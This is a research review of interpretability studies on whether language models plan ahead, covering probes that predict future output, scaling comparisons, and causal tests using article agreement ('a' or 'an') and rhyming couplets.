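Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, asked how much of an entire response one can predict from the prompt's hidden states, before the model has written anything. They chose six properties that the first token should not give away:

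| Property | Task | Chance level |
|---|---|---|
| Length in tokens | Answering general requests | No correlation |
| Number of reasoning steps | Solving mathematics problems | No correlation |
| Which animal appears | Adding a sentence to a story | 25% |
| Which option the model picks | Explaining, then answering a multiple-choice question | 20% |
| Whether the answer is correct | Analysing, then answering a hard question | 50% |
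| Whether the model judges a claim correctly | Discussing a factual claim, then agreeing or disagreeing | 50% |

The probes were small networks with one hidden layer. Dong and colleagues trained them on four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen 2) and on their base versions, which had not been trained to follow instructions. The labels came from each model's own responses.

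The probes beat chance on all six properties. They predicted length and number of steps much better for chat models than for base models. They also beat chance when trained on one dataset and tested on another, and they needed few hidden units, so they were probably not just memorising examples. Dong and colleagues also asked the models to estimate the length of their own answers, and these estimates were much worse than the probes' predictions.

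The probes' accuracy in predicting the animal and whether the answer would be correct started high, fell in the middle of the response and rose again near the end. Dong and colleagues interpret this as an overall plan, followed by local word choice and then a return to the plan. But a fixed plan should stay readable throughout. The dip might also have arisen because they applied probes trained on the prompt's hidden states to states from the middle of a response, which may store the same information differently.

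To study scale, the researchers compared chat models within four families: Llama 2 (7, 13 and 70 billion parameters), Llama 3 (8 and 70 billion), Qwen 2 (7 and 72 billion) and Qwen 2.5 (1.5, 32 and 72 billion). In each family, the probes did better on larger models. Across families, however, a larger model could score below a smaller one, which suggests that design and training matter as well as size.

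The scaling comparison covered only response length and the choice of animal. Dong and colleagues left out correctness because the largest models were right too often to provide a balanced set of examples. They left out base models because they could not find prompts that worked at every size.

The main weakness is that Dong and colleagues compared the probes with chance, not with a program that reads only the prompt. Such a program could also learn that a request for an essay leads to a longer answer than a request for a capital city. Testing on a second dataset doesn't remove the problem, since the same clues work there. The results therefore don't show how much the models had computed beyond what is obvious from the prompt.

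In *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, Ashok and May (2025) found a similar trend when they used linear probes to predict which answer a model would give after writing out an explanation. The probes matched the final answer more often for larger Llama 3 models, from 3 to 70 billion parameters, but did worse on questions that led to longer responses.

This trend could instead arise because better models answer correctly more often. A probe that recovered the correct answer to every question would match the output of a model that is right 60% of the time in 60% of cases, and that of a model that is right 90% of the time in 90%. The better model would appear to have decided further in advance, although the probe had only found the right answer. Ashok and May's data partly fit this explanation, since the probes tended to fail on questions that the model also got wrong.

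### Does the model use what the probe finds?

Hanna and Ameisen object that a model may not have planned what a probe can decode. They tested this objection in an appendix, using Dong and colleagues' animal task.

Llama 3 8B and several Qwen-3 models were given the first sentence of a children's story and asked for one more sentence that introduced an animal. Probes were then trained to predict the animal from the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, using only the cases with the four most common animals. On Llama 3 8B, the probes had F1 scores of 0.6 to 0.7, close to the original result. F1 combines how many cases of each animal a probe finds with how often its predictions of that animal are right. Among the Qwen-3 models, the scores did not rise steadily with size. The 8- and 32-billion-parameter models came close to 0.6, while the others, including the 14-billion-parameter model,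 stayed below 0.5.

Hanna and Ameisen then paired prompts that led to different animals. While the model continued one prompt, they replaced its hidden states at the last prompt token, at every layer, with those from the other prompt. If the model had stored its choice of animal there and relied on it, it should have switched to the other prompt's animal. It did so in under 10% of cases, and in most cases the animal did not change. The effect was larger in Llama 3 8B than in the Qwen-3 models. *Where's the Plan?* reports a similar mismatch for rhymes, where probes improved with size but only one model relied on the states the probes read.

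This is strong evidence that the decoded information had little influence from that position. The models may still have chosen an animal early, because they could still read the story's first sentence and might have stored the choice at another token. Hanna and Ameisen add that the words before the animal were usually generic. A "small, curious" creature could be almost any animal, so the model didn't need to prepare for a particular one.

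### Predicting the events of a story

*Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2026) included the comparison with visible text that earlier work lacked. Each of four models, with 24 to 32 billion parameters, wrote 500 stories from the prompt "Write a long story". A version of GPT-6 then marked the main events, about 12 per story, and labelled each event with one or more things it changed: a character's inner state, a relationship between characters, or the outside world. In a sample of 30 stories, at least two of three human readers accepted 92% of the events.

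At the end of each event, linear probes predicted the labels of later events. Jung and colleagues scored them by average precision, which measures how well a probe ranks events with a label above events without it. A probe with no information scores about the fraction of events that have the label. The text-only predictors used numerical summaries that a separate embedding model made of the same text.

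| Model | Score for the next event | Gain over label frequency | Gain over the better text predictor | Events ahead with a reliable gain over label frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0.70 | 0.23 | 0.09 | 1 to 5 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 0.64 | 0.21 | 0.04 | 1 to 7, and 9 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.08 | 1 to 9 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 0.66 | 0.19 | 0.08 | 1 to 4, and 6 |

The probes could predict event types at least four events ahead in every model, but they reliably beat both text predictors only for the next event. For Gemma, the better text predictor scored slightly higher than the probe from the third event to the eleventh. Much of the probes' long-range success therefore probably comes from the way stories usually develop. Even a predictor given only the length of the story so far scored 0.59 for Gemma's next event, compared with 0.47 for label frequency.

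The advantage for the next event is more interesting, but pre-caching is not needed to explain it. At the end of an event, the model is about to write the words that lead into the next one, so information about the next event helps it choose the next token. A better text predictor might also eliminate the advantage.

Jung and colleagues also used the probe for social events to steer the stories. At every token, they added the probe's direction to the hidden state at one layer, or subtracted it. In OLMo, adding the direction at a strong setting raised the average share of social events by 17 percentage points, and subtracting it at the same strength lowered the share by 24. A random direction of the same strength lowered it by 7. The strongest setting had larger effects but made some stories repetitive or incoherent.

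The same method failed in Gemma, even though the probes were most accurate there. Moderate pushes in either direction reduced the share of social events and made most stories degenerate, and stronger pushes left no recognisable events. Accurate probing evidently does not guarantee that a direction gives control over the text.

The success in OLMo also doesn't show that the model normally uses this direction to prepare for later events. Jung and colleagues applied the push throughout the story, so it could have made each sentence more social as the model wrote it. Because the four models are similar in size and come from different families, the study can't show whether narrative lookahead grows with scale.

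### Why larger models may be easier to probe

Larger models represent many things more clearly, including things unrelated to later text. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) reports probes that separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences in 67 datasets. They succeeded on 13% of the datasets in the smallest Pythia model and 94% in Qwen3-14B, and parameter count was the best predictor of success across 25 models. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) reports a sharper change for pairings the model had to track in its prompt. Probes were near chance at 160 and 410 million parameters, reached roughly 65 to 71% at 1 billion, and improved little beyond that. Neither result involves later text, so if probes for later text also work better in larger models, that need not mean more lookahead.

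A wider hidden state also gives a probe more inputs. In Llama 2, each state has 4,096 numbers at 7 billion parameters and 8,192 at 70 billion, so a linear probe has twice as many weights for the larger model. The larger model also has 80 layers instead of 32, so it had more chances to do well when Dong and colleagues searched over layers for the best probe.

Finally, *On multi-token prediction for efficient LLM inference* reports that larger models concentrate probability on fewer continuations, which may make their output more predictable. When the labels come from each model's own output, the probe may simply have an easier task with the larger model.

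Training can also change how easily future tokens can be decoded from the hidden states of a model of a given size. *Looped Models are Fast Multi-Token Predictors* (2026) compares Llama 3.2 1B with a version trained further to predict the next token from its early layers. That version's intermediate states were better at predicting the next three tokens, although the added losses covered only the next one. This fits the breadcrumbs hypothesis. Czinczoll and colleagues found that training a model to predict four tokens with linear heads made tokens two to five places ahead much easier to decode. But for tokens 12 or more places ahead, the probes did worse than on a model with ordinary training. Comparisons between model families, or between base and chat models, can therefore mix the effects of training and size.

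### Controls for a comparison across sizes

A convincing comparison would use models from one family with the same training data, and would add a control for each of these explanations:

- **Clearer representations:** Probe every model for something in the past as well, such as the word ten tokens back, and check whether accuracy on future content grows faster.
- **Wider states and more layers:** Compress all the states to the same number of dimensions, fix the relative depth in advance, and use equal numbers of training examples. Probes trained on random labels would show how much each one can memorise.
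- **More predictable output:** Use the same human-written text for every model and compare positions where the models are equally certain. For properties of a model's own responses, train a text-only predictor on those responses and report only the gain over it.

If probe accuracy still rose with model size after these checks, that would show that larger models make more information about future text accessible in their hidden states. Distinguishing pre-caching from breadcrumbs would still require probing both vanilla and myopic models at each size.

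More flexible probes are unlikely to settle whether lookahead grows with scale. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues trained a separate nonlinear probe for each distance on their grammar task and still judged the results inconclusive about long-range planning. Probes for future tokens may also miss much of a model's pre-caching, since high-Q features contributed relatively little to decoding in Gemma 2 2B.

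## Causal tests of planning one word ahead

To test whether a model uses the information a probe finds, researchers have to change that information inside the model and check whether the output changes. The choice between "a" and "an" in English is a simple test case, because the article comes before the word that determines it.

### Forward and backward planning

Hanna and Ameisen count a model as planning only if its representation of a later word causes it to produce both that word (forward planning) and earlier words that allow that word to follow (backward planning).

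The prompt "Someone who handles financial records is" can test both. If the model represents "accountant" at "is", that representation should make it write "an" next and "accountant" after that. A model that chose the article without using the coming noun would do best to write "a" every time, because "a" is much more common. The noun is two tokens after "is", the shortest distance the definition allows.

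*What's the plan?* uses the same terms more loosely. It defines forward planning as creating a representation that encodes some property of a later word, and backward planning as using that representation to generate the words in between. It requires the representation to cause the later word only for "successful" planning.

### Larger Qwen-3 models choose "an" more reliably

Hanna and Ameisen collected descriptions of 458 professions and objects, 353 of which take "a" and 105 "an". They put another description and its answer before each one so that the model would continue with an article. A model that always wrote "a" would be right 77% of the time, so they measured recall for each article separately. Recall of "an" is the share of "an" cases in which the model chose "an".

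All the Qwen-3 models had recall above 0.8 for "a". The models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters never chose "an". Recall for "an" rose through the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models and was above 0.8 at 14 billion.

In a second task, the model had to choose between "is" and "are" before giving a number. After "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", the right continuation is "is 1". Only 8 of the 36 possible subtractions leave one animal, so "are" is usually correct. The two smallest models failed when the answer was "is", the 4-billion-parameter model scored just below chance, and the models with 8 billion or more parameters scored perfectly. Even within one family, the size at which a model succeeds depends on the task. It also depends on training, since the versions of Qwen-3 without instruction tuning did slightly better on "an" but much worse on "is".

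The small models could subtract, so their failures had another cause. When Hanna and Ameisen supplied the correct verb, every model continued with the right number. When they supplied the wrong verb, the small models still gave the right number, producing phrases like "there are 1 dog". The models with 14 and 32 billion parameters gave the right number much less often after a wrong verb, apparently because they changed the number to match the verb. On the article task, models given the correct article usually wrote the expected noun.

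However, this shows only that a small model can work out the number when it has to write it. The model may not have the number one token earlier, when it chooses the verb. To choose the verb, a model must do the subtraction and then apply the result to the grammar, all within the layers above a single token. A small model might finish the subtraction too late in those layers, or it might finish in time but not use the result. Researchers have to look inside the model to tell which of these happens.

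### Transcoders and feature circuits

Hanna and Ameisen did this with transcoders. A transcoder is an auxiliary network that researchers train to imitate one of the model's feedforward networks. It takes the same input vector h and computes

z = f(W₁h + b₁)

output ≈ W₂z + b₂

where f sets negative numbers to zero. The vector z is much longer than h, with 163,840 entries per layer for Qwen-3. Training penalises active entries, so only a few are above zero at any token, and each tends to respond to one recognisable thing. These entries are the features. The sparse autoencoder that Rofin and colleagues used on Gemma breaks a hidden state into features. A transcoder breaks up a step of the computation instead, which lets researchers follow how features in one layer activate features in later ones.

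To label a feature, they look at the texts that activate it most and at the tokens whose scores it raises most.

A feature circuit is a map of the influences between features for one prompt. To build one, Hanna and Ameisen replace the feedforward networks with transcoders and add back the transcoders' errors. They also hold the attention weights and the scaling of the hidden states fixed. Every remaining step is linear, so they can calculate exactly how much one feature directly adds to another. However, the map leaves out any effect a feature has on the attention weights.

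In the 14-billion-parameter model's circuit for the accountant prompt, features for "accountant" activate features that promote the start of that word, which in turn activate features that promote "an". The "accountant" features respond to the word wherever it appears, so they do not seem to be specialised for planning.

### Removing and boosting the planned word

To test these maps, Hanna and Ameisen changed the features while the model ran. They counted a feature as a planning feature if it was active at "is" and either raised the score of the planned word or had that word in five of the ten texts that activated it most.

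In cases that a model had got right, setting the planning features to zero lowered the probability of "an". In cases it had got wrong, multiplying the features by five raised it sharply. This worked in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models as well as in the largest. Neither change had much effect where the correct article was "a", which makes sense if "a" is the default and the planning features matter mainly for overriding it. Multiplying randomly chosen features did not help, but removing random ones occasionally did some harm.

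An "accountant" feature could produce these effects without any further computation if the vector it adds to the hidden state happens to resemble the output vector for "an", since it would then raise the score of "an" directly. To test this, Hanna and Ameisen repeated both interventions with all the other features frozen, which left only the direct route to the output. Removing the planning features now did less harm, and multiplying them lowered the probability of the correct article as often as it raised it. Most of the effect must therefore pass through intermediate features, such as those that promote "an".

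On "an" prompts, the two smallest models had very few active planning features. The 4- and 8-billion-parameter models had many when they chose correctly and notably fewer when they did not, while the 14-billion-parameter model had many either way. The mid-sized models thus seem able to use the noun to choose the article, but they often fail to represent the noun strongly enough at the right moment. As with probe scores, though, larger models may have higher counts simply because they represent everything more clearly.

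The experiments on "a" and "an" measure only the article, so the evidence for forward planning comes from other experiments. When Hanna and Ameisen boosted planning features while the models continued children's stories, the models often wrote the planned word but seldom put "a" or "an" before it. Apparently, strongly representing a noun is not enough to make a model write an article when the sentence does not already call for one.

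### Weaker results in Spanish, better ones in Chinese

The Spanish article "el" or "la" depends on the gender of the noun, so choosing it also requires looking one word ahead. Hanna and Ameisen tested this with descriptions of 411 nouns. Recall of "la", the less common form in their data, rose with model size but never exceeded 0.6. Removing or boosting planning features had little effect, mainly because few were active. The features they found responded to the noun's English equivalent, which has no gender. Hanna and Ameisen suspect that Qwen-3 is not very good at Spanish.

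It is much better at Chinese, in which a number needs a measure word that suits the noun, like "loaf" in "a loaf of bread". Hanna and Ameisen tested swaps among ten sentences. In each swap, they suppressed one sentence's planning features and boosted another's. The share of swaps that produced the other sentence's measure word generally rose with model size, from 20% to 52%. Swaps limited to the direct route worked about half as well. This suggests part of the effect in Chinese needs no intermediate features, perhaps because some measure words are close in meaning to their nouns. With so few sentences, the exact percentages are unreliable, but the trend matches the English results.

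### Steering the answer in 23 models

The researchers in *What's the plan?* used a simpler intervention that needs no transcoders, which let them test 23 models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They paired nouns that take different articles, such as "elephant" and "whale", and used questions that suggest one of the nouns without naming it. To steer from "elephant" to "whale", they calculated

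s = 1.5 × (average state for whale questions − average state for elephant questions)

Both averages come from the same layer and position near the end of the question. The researchers added s to the hidden state at that one position while the model read a new question about elephants. They chose the layer and position that worked best for each model. The position was usually the last word of the question and sometimes the question mark.

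Steering towards a noun that takes the other article shifted all 23 models towards that article. It was less effective at making them write the noun itself. When a question strongly suggested one noun, the steered models wrote the target noun far less often than unsteered models did when asked about the target. Steering had a stronger effect on neutral questions such as "What large mammal is endangered?", especially in instruction-tuned models.

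These results are good evidence that the article depends on the upcoming answer, but weaker evidence about when the model computes that answer. The hidden state at the end of a question about elephants contains a lot of information about elephants, whether or not the model has computed an answer. Steering may therefore change the model's representation of the question's topic, and the model may compute the answer only when it is about to write the article. That would still be lookahead of one word, but not a plan formed at the end of the question.

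A smaller experiment on Gemma 3 27B used subtraction questions, with "is" or "are" before the number. Its purpose was to distinguish planning from what the researchers call improvisation, in which the model finds the right verb without representing the answer. The results differed by direction:

| Correct answer | Steered towards | Verb changed to match | Number changed to match |
|---|---|---|---|
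| 3 | 1 | 9.4% | 9.0% |
| 1 | 3 | 52.8% | 0% |

The first row supports planning. When the researchers typed "is" into the answer instead of steering the model, it never wrote "1", so the changed verb cannot explain the changed number. In the second row, the verb often changed but the number never did, which fits improvisation at least as well as planning.

### A forecast of the next noun

Kim and Lee (2026), in *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, examined how three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters choose between "a" and "an". The choice depends on the next word's sound rather than its spelling, so "hour" takes "an" and "university" takes "a". They found a single direction in each model's word embeddings (the vectors that represent individual tokens) that separates words that start with a vowel sound from the rest. They fitted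 this direction only to words with regular spelling, but it correctly classified 129 of 132 exceptions across the three models.

Kim and Lee then trained a probe on the hidden state just before the article, adapting the method of Future Lens. The probe predicts the final hidden state at the next position, from which the model will choose the word after the article. In the late layers, that word was among the probe's top five predictions about 90% of the time, much more often than for randomly chosen positions. However, they kept only cases in which the model's top prediction was correct for both the article and the next word, so the 90% figure applies to text that the model already predicts well.

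The causal test used the probe to translate the sound direction back to the position before the article, then moved the hidden state along it to a value typical of the other article. At the best layers, this changed the model's choice of article in about 84 to 90% of cases. The same procedure changed 86% of choices in Llama 3.3 70B, so the effect was no stronger in a model more than twenty times larger.

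Steering could succeed this often even if a forecast of the noun does not normally determine the article. Near the last layer, the hidden state already encodes which article the model is about to write. The probe can use that as a clue to the word after the article, since "an" implies a vowel sound. The translated direction may therefore partly represent "an" itself, in which case moving along it would change the article even if the model had forecast nothing. Steering worked only in late layers, after the forecast had appeared, which fits this explanation. Kim and Lee also measured only whether the article changed, so their test covers backward planning at most.

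They found similar but weaker effects in French and Italian models with 7 billion parameters. Steering changed 75% of choices between "le" or "la" and "l'" in French, and 66% of choices between "un" and "uno" in Italian. Models can evidently look one word ahead in languages close to Spanish, which makes it more plausible that Qwen-3 did poorly in Spanish because it is weak in that language. But the French and Italian choices depend on the next word's sound, while the Spanish choice depends on its gender, which may be harder to represent.

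### Why the reported thresholds differ

Hanna and Ameisen conclude that planning emerges with scale, whereas *What's the plan?* describes it as a universal mechanism that is present from 1 billion parameters. Much of this disagreement comes from what each group asked of its models:

| | Hanna and Ameisen | *What's the plan?* | Kim and Lee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | A description after one worked example | A question after two worked examples | Wikipedia text that the model predicts correctly |
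| Intervention | Remove or multiply features for the noun | Shift the state near the end of the question | Shift the state just before the article |
| Main sign of planning | The model usually picks the right article without help, and noun features contribute | The article shifts in the right direction | The article flips |

A small model could pass the second test and fail the first. If steering raised its probability of "an" from 5% to 15%, the shift would be in the right direction, but the model would still usually write "a". *What's the plan?* also reports weaker evidence of planning in smaller models, and Hanna and Ameisen found what they call nascent mechanisms at 4 and 8 billion parameters. Both sets of results are consistent with a link from noun to article that exists in fairly small models and is more reliable in larger ones.

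The prompts probably matter too. The two worked examples in *What's the plan?* are "a bicycle" and "an airplane", so the model has just seen both articles. Hanna and Ameisen drew their single example at random from a set in which 77% of the nouns take "a". A small model that tends to repeat what it has just seen would then write "a" even more often. *What's the plan?* also used fairly easy questions, keeping only those that at least two of three small test models had answered correctly.

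An older experiment shows how much a model's choice of "an" depends on the prompt's wording. In *We Found An Neuron in GPT-2*, researchers struggled to find any prompt for which GPT-2 small would choose "an", so they switched to GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters). When the prompt was a sentence about picking a pear from a pear tree, followed by "I climbed up the apple tree and picked", the larger model gave "an" a probability of 64%. Qwen-3 1.7B, with more than twice as many parameters, never chose "an" on Hanna and Ameisen's task. But the GPT-2 prompt already contains the word "apple", so the model did not have to work out the noun from a description. On about 10 million tokens of varied text, GPT-2 Large made "an" its top prediction 1,500 times, although the word occurred 12,000 times.

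To settle how far planning grows with size, researchers could give all 23 models the same prompts and report how often each one chooses "an" without steering. They could then check whether steering helps less in the models that already choose well.

### Is "an accountant" a single unit?

A sceptic could say that these models do not plan at all, because they may store "an accountant" as one long word. Writing "an" would then be just the first step in writing that word, as with any word that spans several tokens. Hanna and Ameisen reply that the same mechanism appears in "there is 1 dog left", where the model is much less likely to be treating the verb and the number as a unit.

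Their story experiment also counts against the objection. If "an accountant" were a single unit, boosting its features should have made the models write the article along with the noun, but they usually wrote the noun without the article.

Kim and Lee provide further evidence using invented words, which the models could not have stored because they had never seen them after an article. They created 500 artificial word vectors, varied only how much of the vowel-sound direction each one contained, and asked the models to translate a Chinese sentence that included the invented word. The models nearly always chose "a" when the vector contained the amount typical of words that start with a consonant sound, and mostly chose "an" when it contained the amount typical of words that start with a vowel sound. At least in this task, the models must therefore have combined the article with the word as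 they wrote.

### How much a one-word horizon says about lookahead

The agreement experiments provide some of the clearest causal evidence that larger models make better use of a word they have not yet written. They provide little evidence about pre-caching, because even myopic training would reward a model for representing "accountant" when predicting "an". Recall of "an" could therefore rise with model size even if pre-caching did not.

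These tests also cannot show whether larger models look further ahead, since the noun is always one word beyond the article. Better recall means a model looks one word ahead more reliably. In the same team's experiments on rhyming couplets, even the 14-billion-parameter model showed little backward planning over a whole line.

Success at one kind of agreement also doesn't imply a general ability to plan. Hanna and Ameisen think that models learn separate planning mechanisms for different tasks, starting with the most common and useful cases. *What's the plan?* also found that answering questions and rhyming depend on different attention heads. On this view, a larger model plans in more situations because it has room for more of these mechanisms.

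The reward for learning any one of them can be very small. In the text that the GPT-2 researchers used, "an" was about one token in 830. Raising its probability from 0.1 to 0.8 at every occurrence would lower the average loss by only about 0.0025, roughly a fiftieth of the myopia gap in GPT-2 small. This fits Hanna and Ameisen's suggestion that models learn to plan only after they have exhausted easier ways to reduce their loss. They add that teacher forcing may weaken the incentive further, because the model never has to continue from its own wrong article. Training a model on its own output would make it do so, which might strengthen the incentive.

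## Causal tests of planning a line ahead in rhyming couplets

A rhyming couplet, a pair of lines whose last words rhyme, extends the test of planning from one word to a whole line. As Anthropic points out, the second line must both rhyme with the first and make sense.

A model that plans would choose a rhyming word, or at least a sound, before it starts the second line of a couplet, and then pick words that lead there. A model that improvises would write a sensible line and choose a rhyming word only at the end, by attending to the last word of the first line, which is still in the text. It would risk reaching a point where no rhyming word fits. Both strategies can produce good rhymes, but only planning makes the words in the middle of the line depend on the rhyme.

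The position where researchers intervene also matters. Suppose the first line ends in "fright", and they replace the hidden state at that word with the one for "fear". Even a model that improvises would then end its second line with a word like "appear", because any model that rhymes must use the last word of the first line. The new rhyme would therefore not be evidence of planning. Intervening at the newline after the first line is a better test, because the newline has no sound of its own. If a change there alters the rhyme, the model must have stored something about the rhyme at that position before it began the second line.

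### Claude 3.5 Haiku and the starving rabbit

Anthropic's researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the newline, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote that the hunger was "a powerful habit". The new line also dropped the comparison with "like", as backward planning predicts.

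*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) describes two further tests from the same research. In the first, the researchers suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" and boosted a feature for "green" at each position in the prompt in turn. Only the change at the newline affected the last word. In the second, they boosted a planned word in 25 randomly chosen poems, and Claude ended its line with that word in 70% of cases.

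These results are the clearest evidence that any language model plans a line ahead, but the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Their tools may have missed some features, or Claude may not always plan. The 70% figure covers only the last words of lines, so the evidence that Claude also adapts the middle of the line comes from a few examples. Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the experiment, because the model is closed.

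Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, gave the carrot line to the open model Gemma 2 2B, which continued with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." They counted a feature as planning if it promoted a specific later word and if suppressing it early changed the next token, changed at least one token after that and removed the later word. No feature met these conditions. The model apparently improvised, since features for "habit" mattered only just before it wrote the word, when they combined clues about sound with clues about compulsion, such as "had to grab".

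Their conditions cover only specific words, so they could miss a plan for a sound. But the same model met these conditions on some programming problems. For example, while writing code to sort pairs by their second element, it represented the "1" that selects that element several tokens before writing it. Suppressing this feature made the model close the bracket early. A single couplet is therefore not enough to rule out planning in other poems.

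### How Qwen-3 models look back for the rhyme

Hanna and Ameisen used many more couplets. They had Qwen-3 32B write 985 first lines on 43 topics, so the models they tested were unlikely to have memorised the answers. They then asked models of different sizes for the second line and used a pronouncing dictionary to check whether the last words rhymed. The smallest models mostly failed, while the 14-billion-parameter model succeeded about 60% of the time, or 80% if matching vowels counted, as in "craze" and "page". After a line that ended in "root", for instance, the 1.7-billion-parameter model finished with "love" and the 14-billion-parameter model with "fruit".

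Feature circuits for up to 100 successful couplets per model showed how the larger models did this. These models showed little sign of a plan at the start of the second line. As the line neared its end, features that respond near the end of a line of poetry became active and directed attention to the end of the first line. Attention then copied features for the first line's final sound, such as "rhymes with -ayed", into the second line, where they made a rhyming word more likely.

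Interventions supported this account. When Hanna and Ameisen boosted the near-end features early in the line, all but the smallest model rhymed more than two tokens too soon, and sometimes kept rhyming, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray". When they suppressed those features, the larger models rhymed less than 20% of the time on couplets they had previously completed correctly.

To test for planning, Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the original rhyme's features at the end of the first line and boosted those of a different rhyme. The 8- and 14-billion-parameter models switched to the new rhyme in about 40% of cases, which is fairly high given how often they rhyme at all. Hanna and Ameisen count this as forward planning, but a model that only looks back at the end of the first line would also have found the new sound there.

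In the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models, but not in the two smallest, steering changed the second line earlier than random sampling did, so the rhyme had some influence before the last word. Hanna and Ameisen then checked whether the changed words suited the new rhyme. They removed the last word from the original line and from the steered line, and had the model complete each one while they continued to steer. It reached the new rhyme about equally often in both, so the changed words had not made the new rhyme more likely.

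This test could miss a small amount of backward planning. Strong steering may make a model produce the new rhyme after almost any line, which would hide a small advantage for lines that lead up to it. Hanna and Ameisen also note that the results for the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models were slightly in the direction expected if the models plan.

### Phrases that lead up to a word

A few of the couplet circuits came closer to planning. In one, a feature for "night" was active before the model wrote "in the night", so the model may have chosen the word first and then the phrase to fit it. Hanna and Ameisen looked for such features in each model and boosted them while the model continued fragments of children's stories, where no rhyme was required.

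They then checked whether the model wrote the target word, whether the text was coherent up to that point, and whether the words before it had changed to suit it. In one success, a girl who originally "saw a cat and started to follow it" now "saw a cat in the night". Boosting "dream" often produced "recurring dream" or "American dream". Larger models wrote the target word more often and adapted the phrase more often, but even the 14-billion-parameter model met all three conditions in only about 10% of cases.

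The rise suggests that larger models are better at preparing for a word across a short phrase. It is weaker evidence that they usually do so, because the researchers boosted the features to several times their normal strength and found such features in only a small minority of couplets. As with "an accountant", a model might also treat a common phrase like "in the night" as a single unit.

### Completing the second line without the first

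*What's the plan?* found more backward planning, partly because its test was different. The researchers prepared 1,050 first lines from 10 rhyme families, such as words that rhyme with "light", and tested the same 23 models as in their work on "a" and "an". For each family, each model completed 20 first lines 50 times each, producing 1,000 couplets per family.

Their regeneration test has three steps:

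1. The model writes a second line in the normal way.
2. The researchers delete the first line and the last word of the second.
3. The model completes what remains, without any sign that the text came from a couplet.

One line, for example, began "And stood for years, enduring every" and originally ended in "trick", to rhyme with "brick". If the model chose "enduring every" because the phrase leads to "trick", it should write "trick", or another word from the same rhyme family, more often than chance. The researchers estimated chance from how often words from the other rhyme families appeared. All 23 models scored above chance, and larger models generally scored higher.

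Topic could explain some of this. "Night", "light" and "bright" rhyme, but they also suit the same subjects. A first line that ends in "night" might lead to a second line about darkness, which could naturally end in "light" even if the rhyme had no influence. A second version of the test partly addresses this. The researchers steered each model from one rhyme family to another and then regenerated the last word of the steered line. The new family appeared about as often as the original family did without steering, even though the first line had not changed. But they calculated the steering vectors from lines that ended in words like "night" and "light", so the vectors may encode some information about topic as well as sound.

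The test also can't show how far ahead a model planned. It deletes only the last word, so a model would pass even if the rhyme affected only the few words before it, such as "in the" before "night". Repeating the test with the last two, three or four words deleted would show how early in the line the rhyme starts to affect word choice.

The researchers also fed the same second line to the steered and unsteered versions of a model and looked for the first point at which their predictions differed. Larger models showed more differences over the line as a whole, but size had much less effect on how early the first difference appeared. This suggests that larger models adapt the line to the rhyme more, without starting much earlier.

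### Steering at the last word and at the newline

Steering at the last word of the first line made every model switch to the target rhyme, nearly all of them about as often as they normally rhymed. As in Hanna and Ameisen's experiment, a model that improvises could also do this. Steering at the newline had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B, where it worked almost as well as steering at the last word.

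In Gemma 2 9B, the researchers traced how the stored rhyme reaches the second line. They chose four couplets and, in each, a point where steering changed the next word from the start of one ending (such as "every trick") to the start of another (such as "sun and rain"). Two attention heads carried 59 to 93% of the effect. At every point in the second line, these heads read from the last word of the first line and from the newline, but they influenced the output only at certain points, usually near the end.

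Features for words that rhyme with "night" also behave differently in two models of nearly the same size. In Gemma 2 9B, such a feature is active on the rhyming word and on the newline after the first line, but not on the newline after the second, where no further rhyme is needed. In Llama 3.1 8B, a similar feature is active on rhyming words but not on newlines.

Both models with a newline effect stored the rhyme sound more reliably than any particular word. Steering at the newline towards either "night" or "light", which belong to the same rhyme family, changed the word's probability by at most 20% in Gemma 2 9B and 50% in Gemma 3 27B. The researchers suggest that planning for specific words, as in Claude, may emerge in larger models, but a comparison of two models on one prompt gives this little support.

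### When a readable rhyme has no effect

*Where's the Plan?* tests 14 models from the Qwen-3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, with up to 70 billion parameters. It compares what probes can read at the newline with what the models use.

The probes predicted the last word of the second line from a single hidden state. The researchers measured how much the newline stood out by taking the accuracy of a probe there and subtracting the accuracy of a probe at the first token of the second line. In Gemma 3, the difference rose from 0.11 at 1 billion parameters to 0.38 at 27 billion. In the other two families, only the largest models had a clear difference. On this evidence alone, all three families would seem to plan more as they grow.

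The researchers then used activation patching. They wrote five pairs of prompts whose first lines ended in words with similar meanings but different sounds, such as "fright" and "fear" or "grief" and "pain". While the model completed one prompt, they replaced its hidden state at a chosen position with the hidden state from the other prompt. Because the meanings were close, a change of rhyme was more likely to come from the sound than from the topic. The table shows how often the second line rhymed with the other prompt's first line when the researchers replaced the states at every layer.

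| Model | Parameters | Patched at the last word (%) | Patched at the newline (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 | 0.6 billion | 1 | 7 |
| Qwen-3 | 1.7 billion | 15 | 2 |
| Qwen-3 | 4 billion | 42 | 7 |
| Qwen-3 | 8 billion | 53 | 2 |
| Qwen-3 | 14 billion | 63 | 7 |
| Qwen-3 | 32 billion | 76 | 1 |
| Gemma 3 | 1 billion | 37 | 1 |
| Gemma 3 | 4 billion | 78 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 | 12 billion | 90 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 | 27 billion | 85 | 67 |
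| Llama 3 | 1 billion | 59 | 2 |
| Llama 3 | 3 billion | 87 | 0 |
| Llama 3 | 8 billion | 79 | 0 |
| Llama 3 | 70 billion | 75 | 2 |

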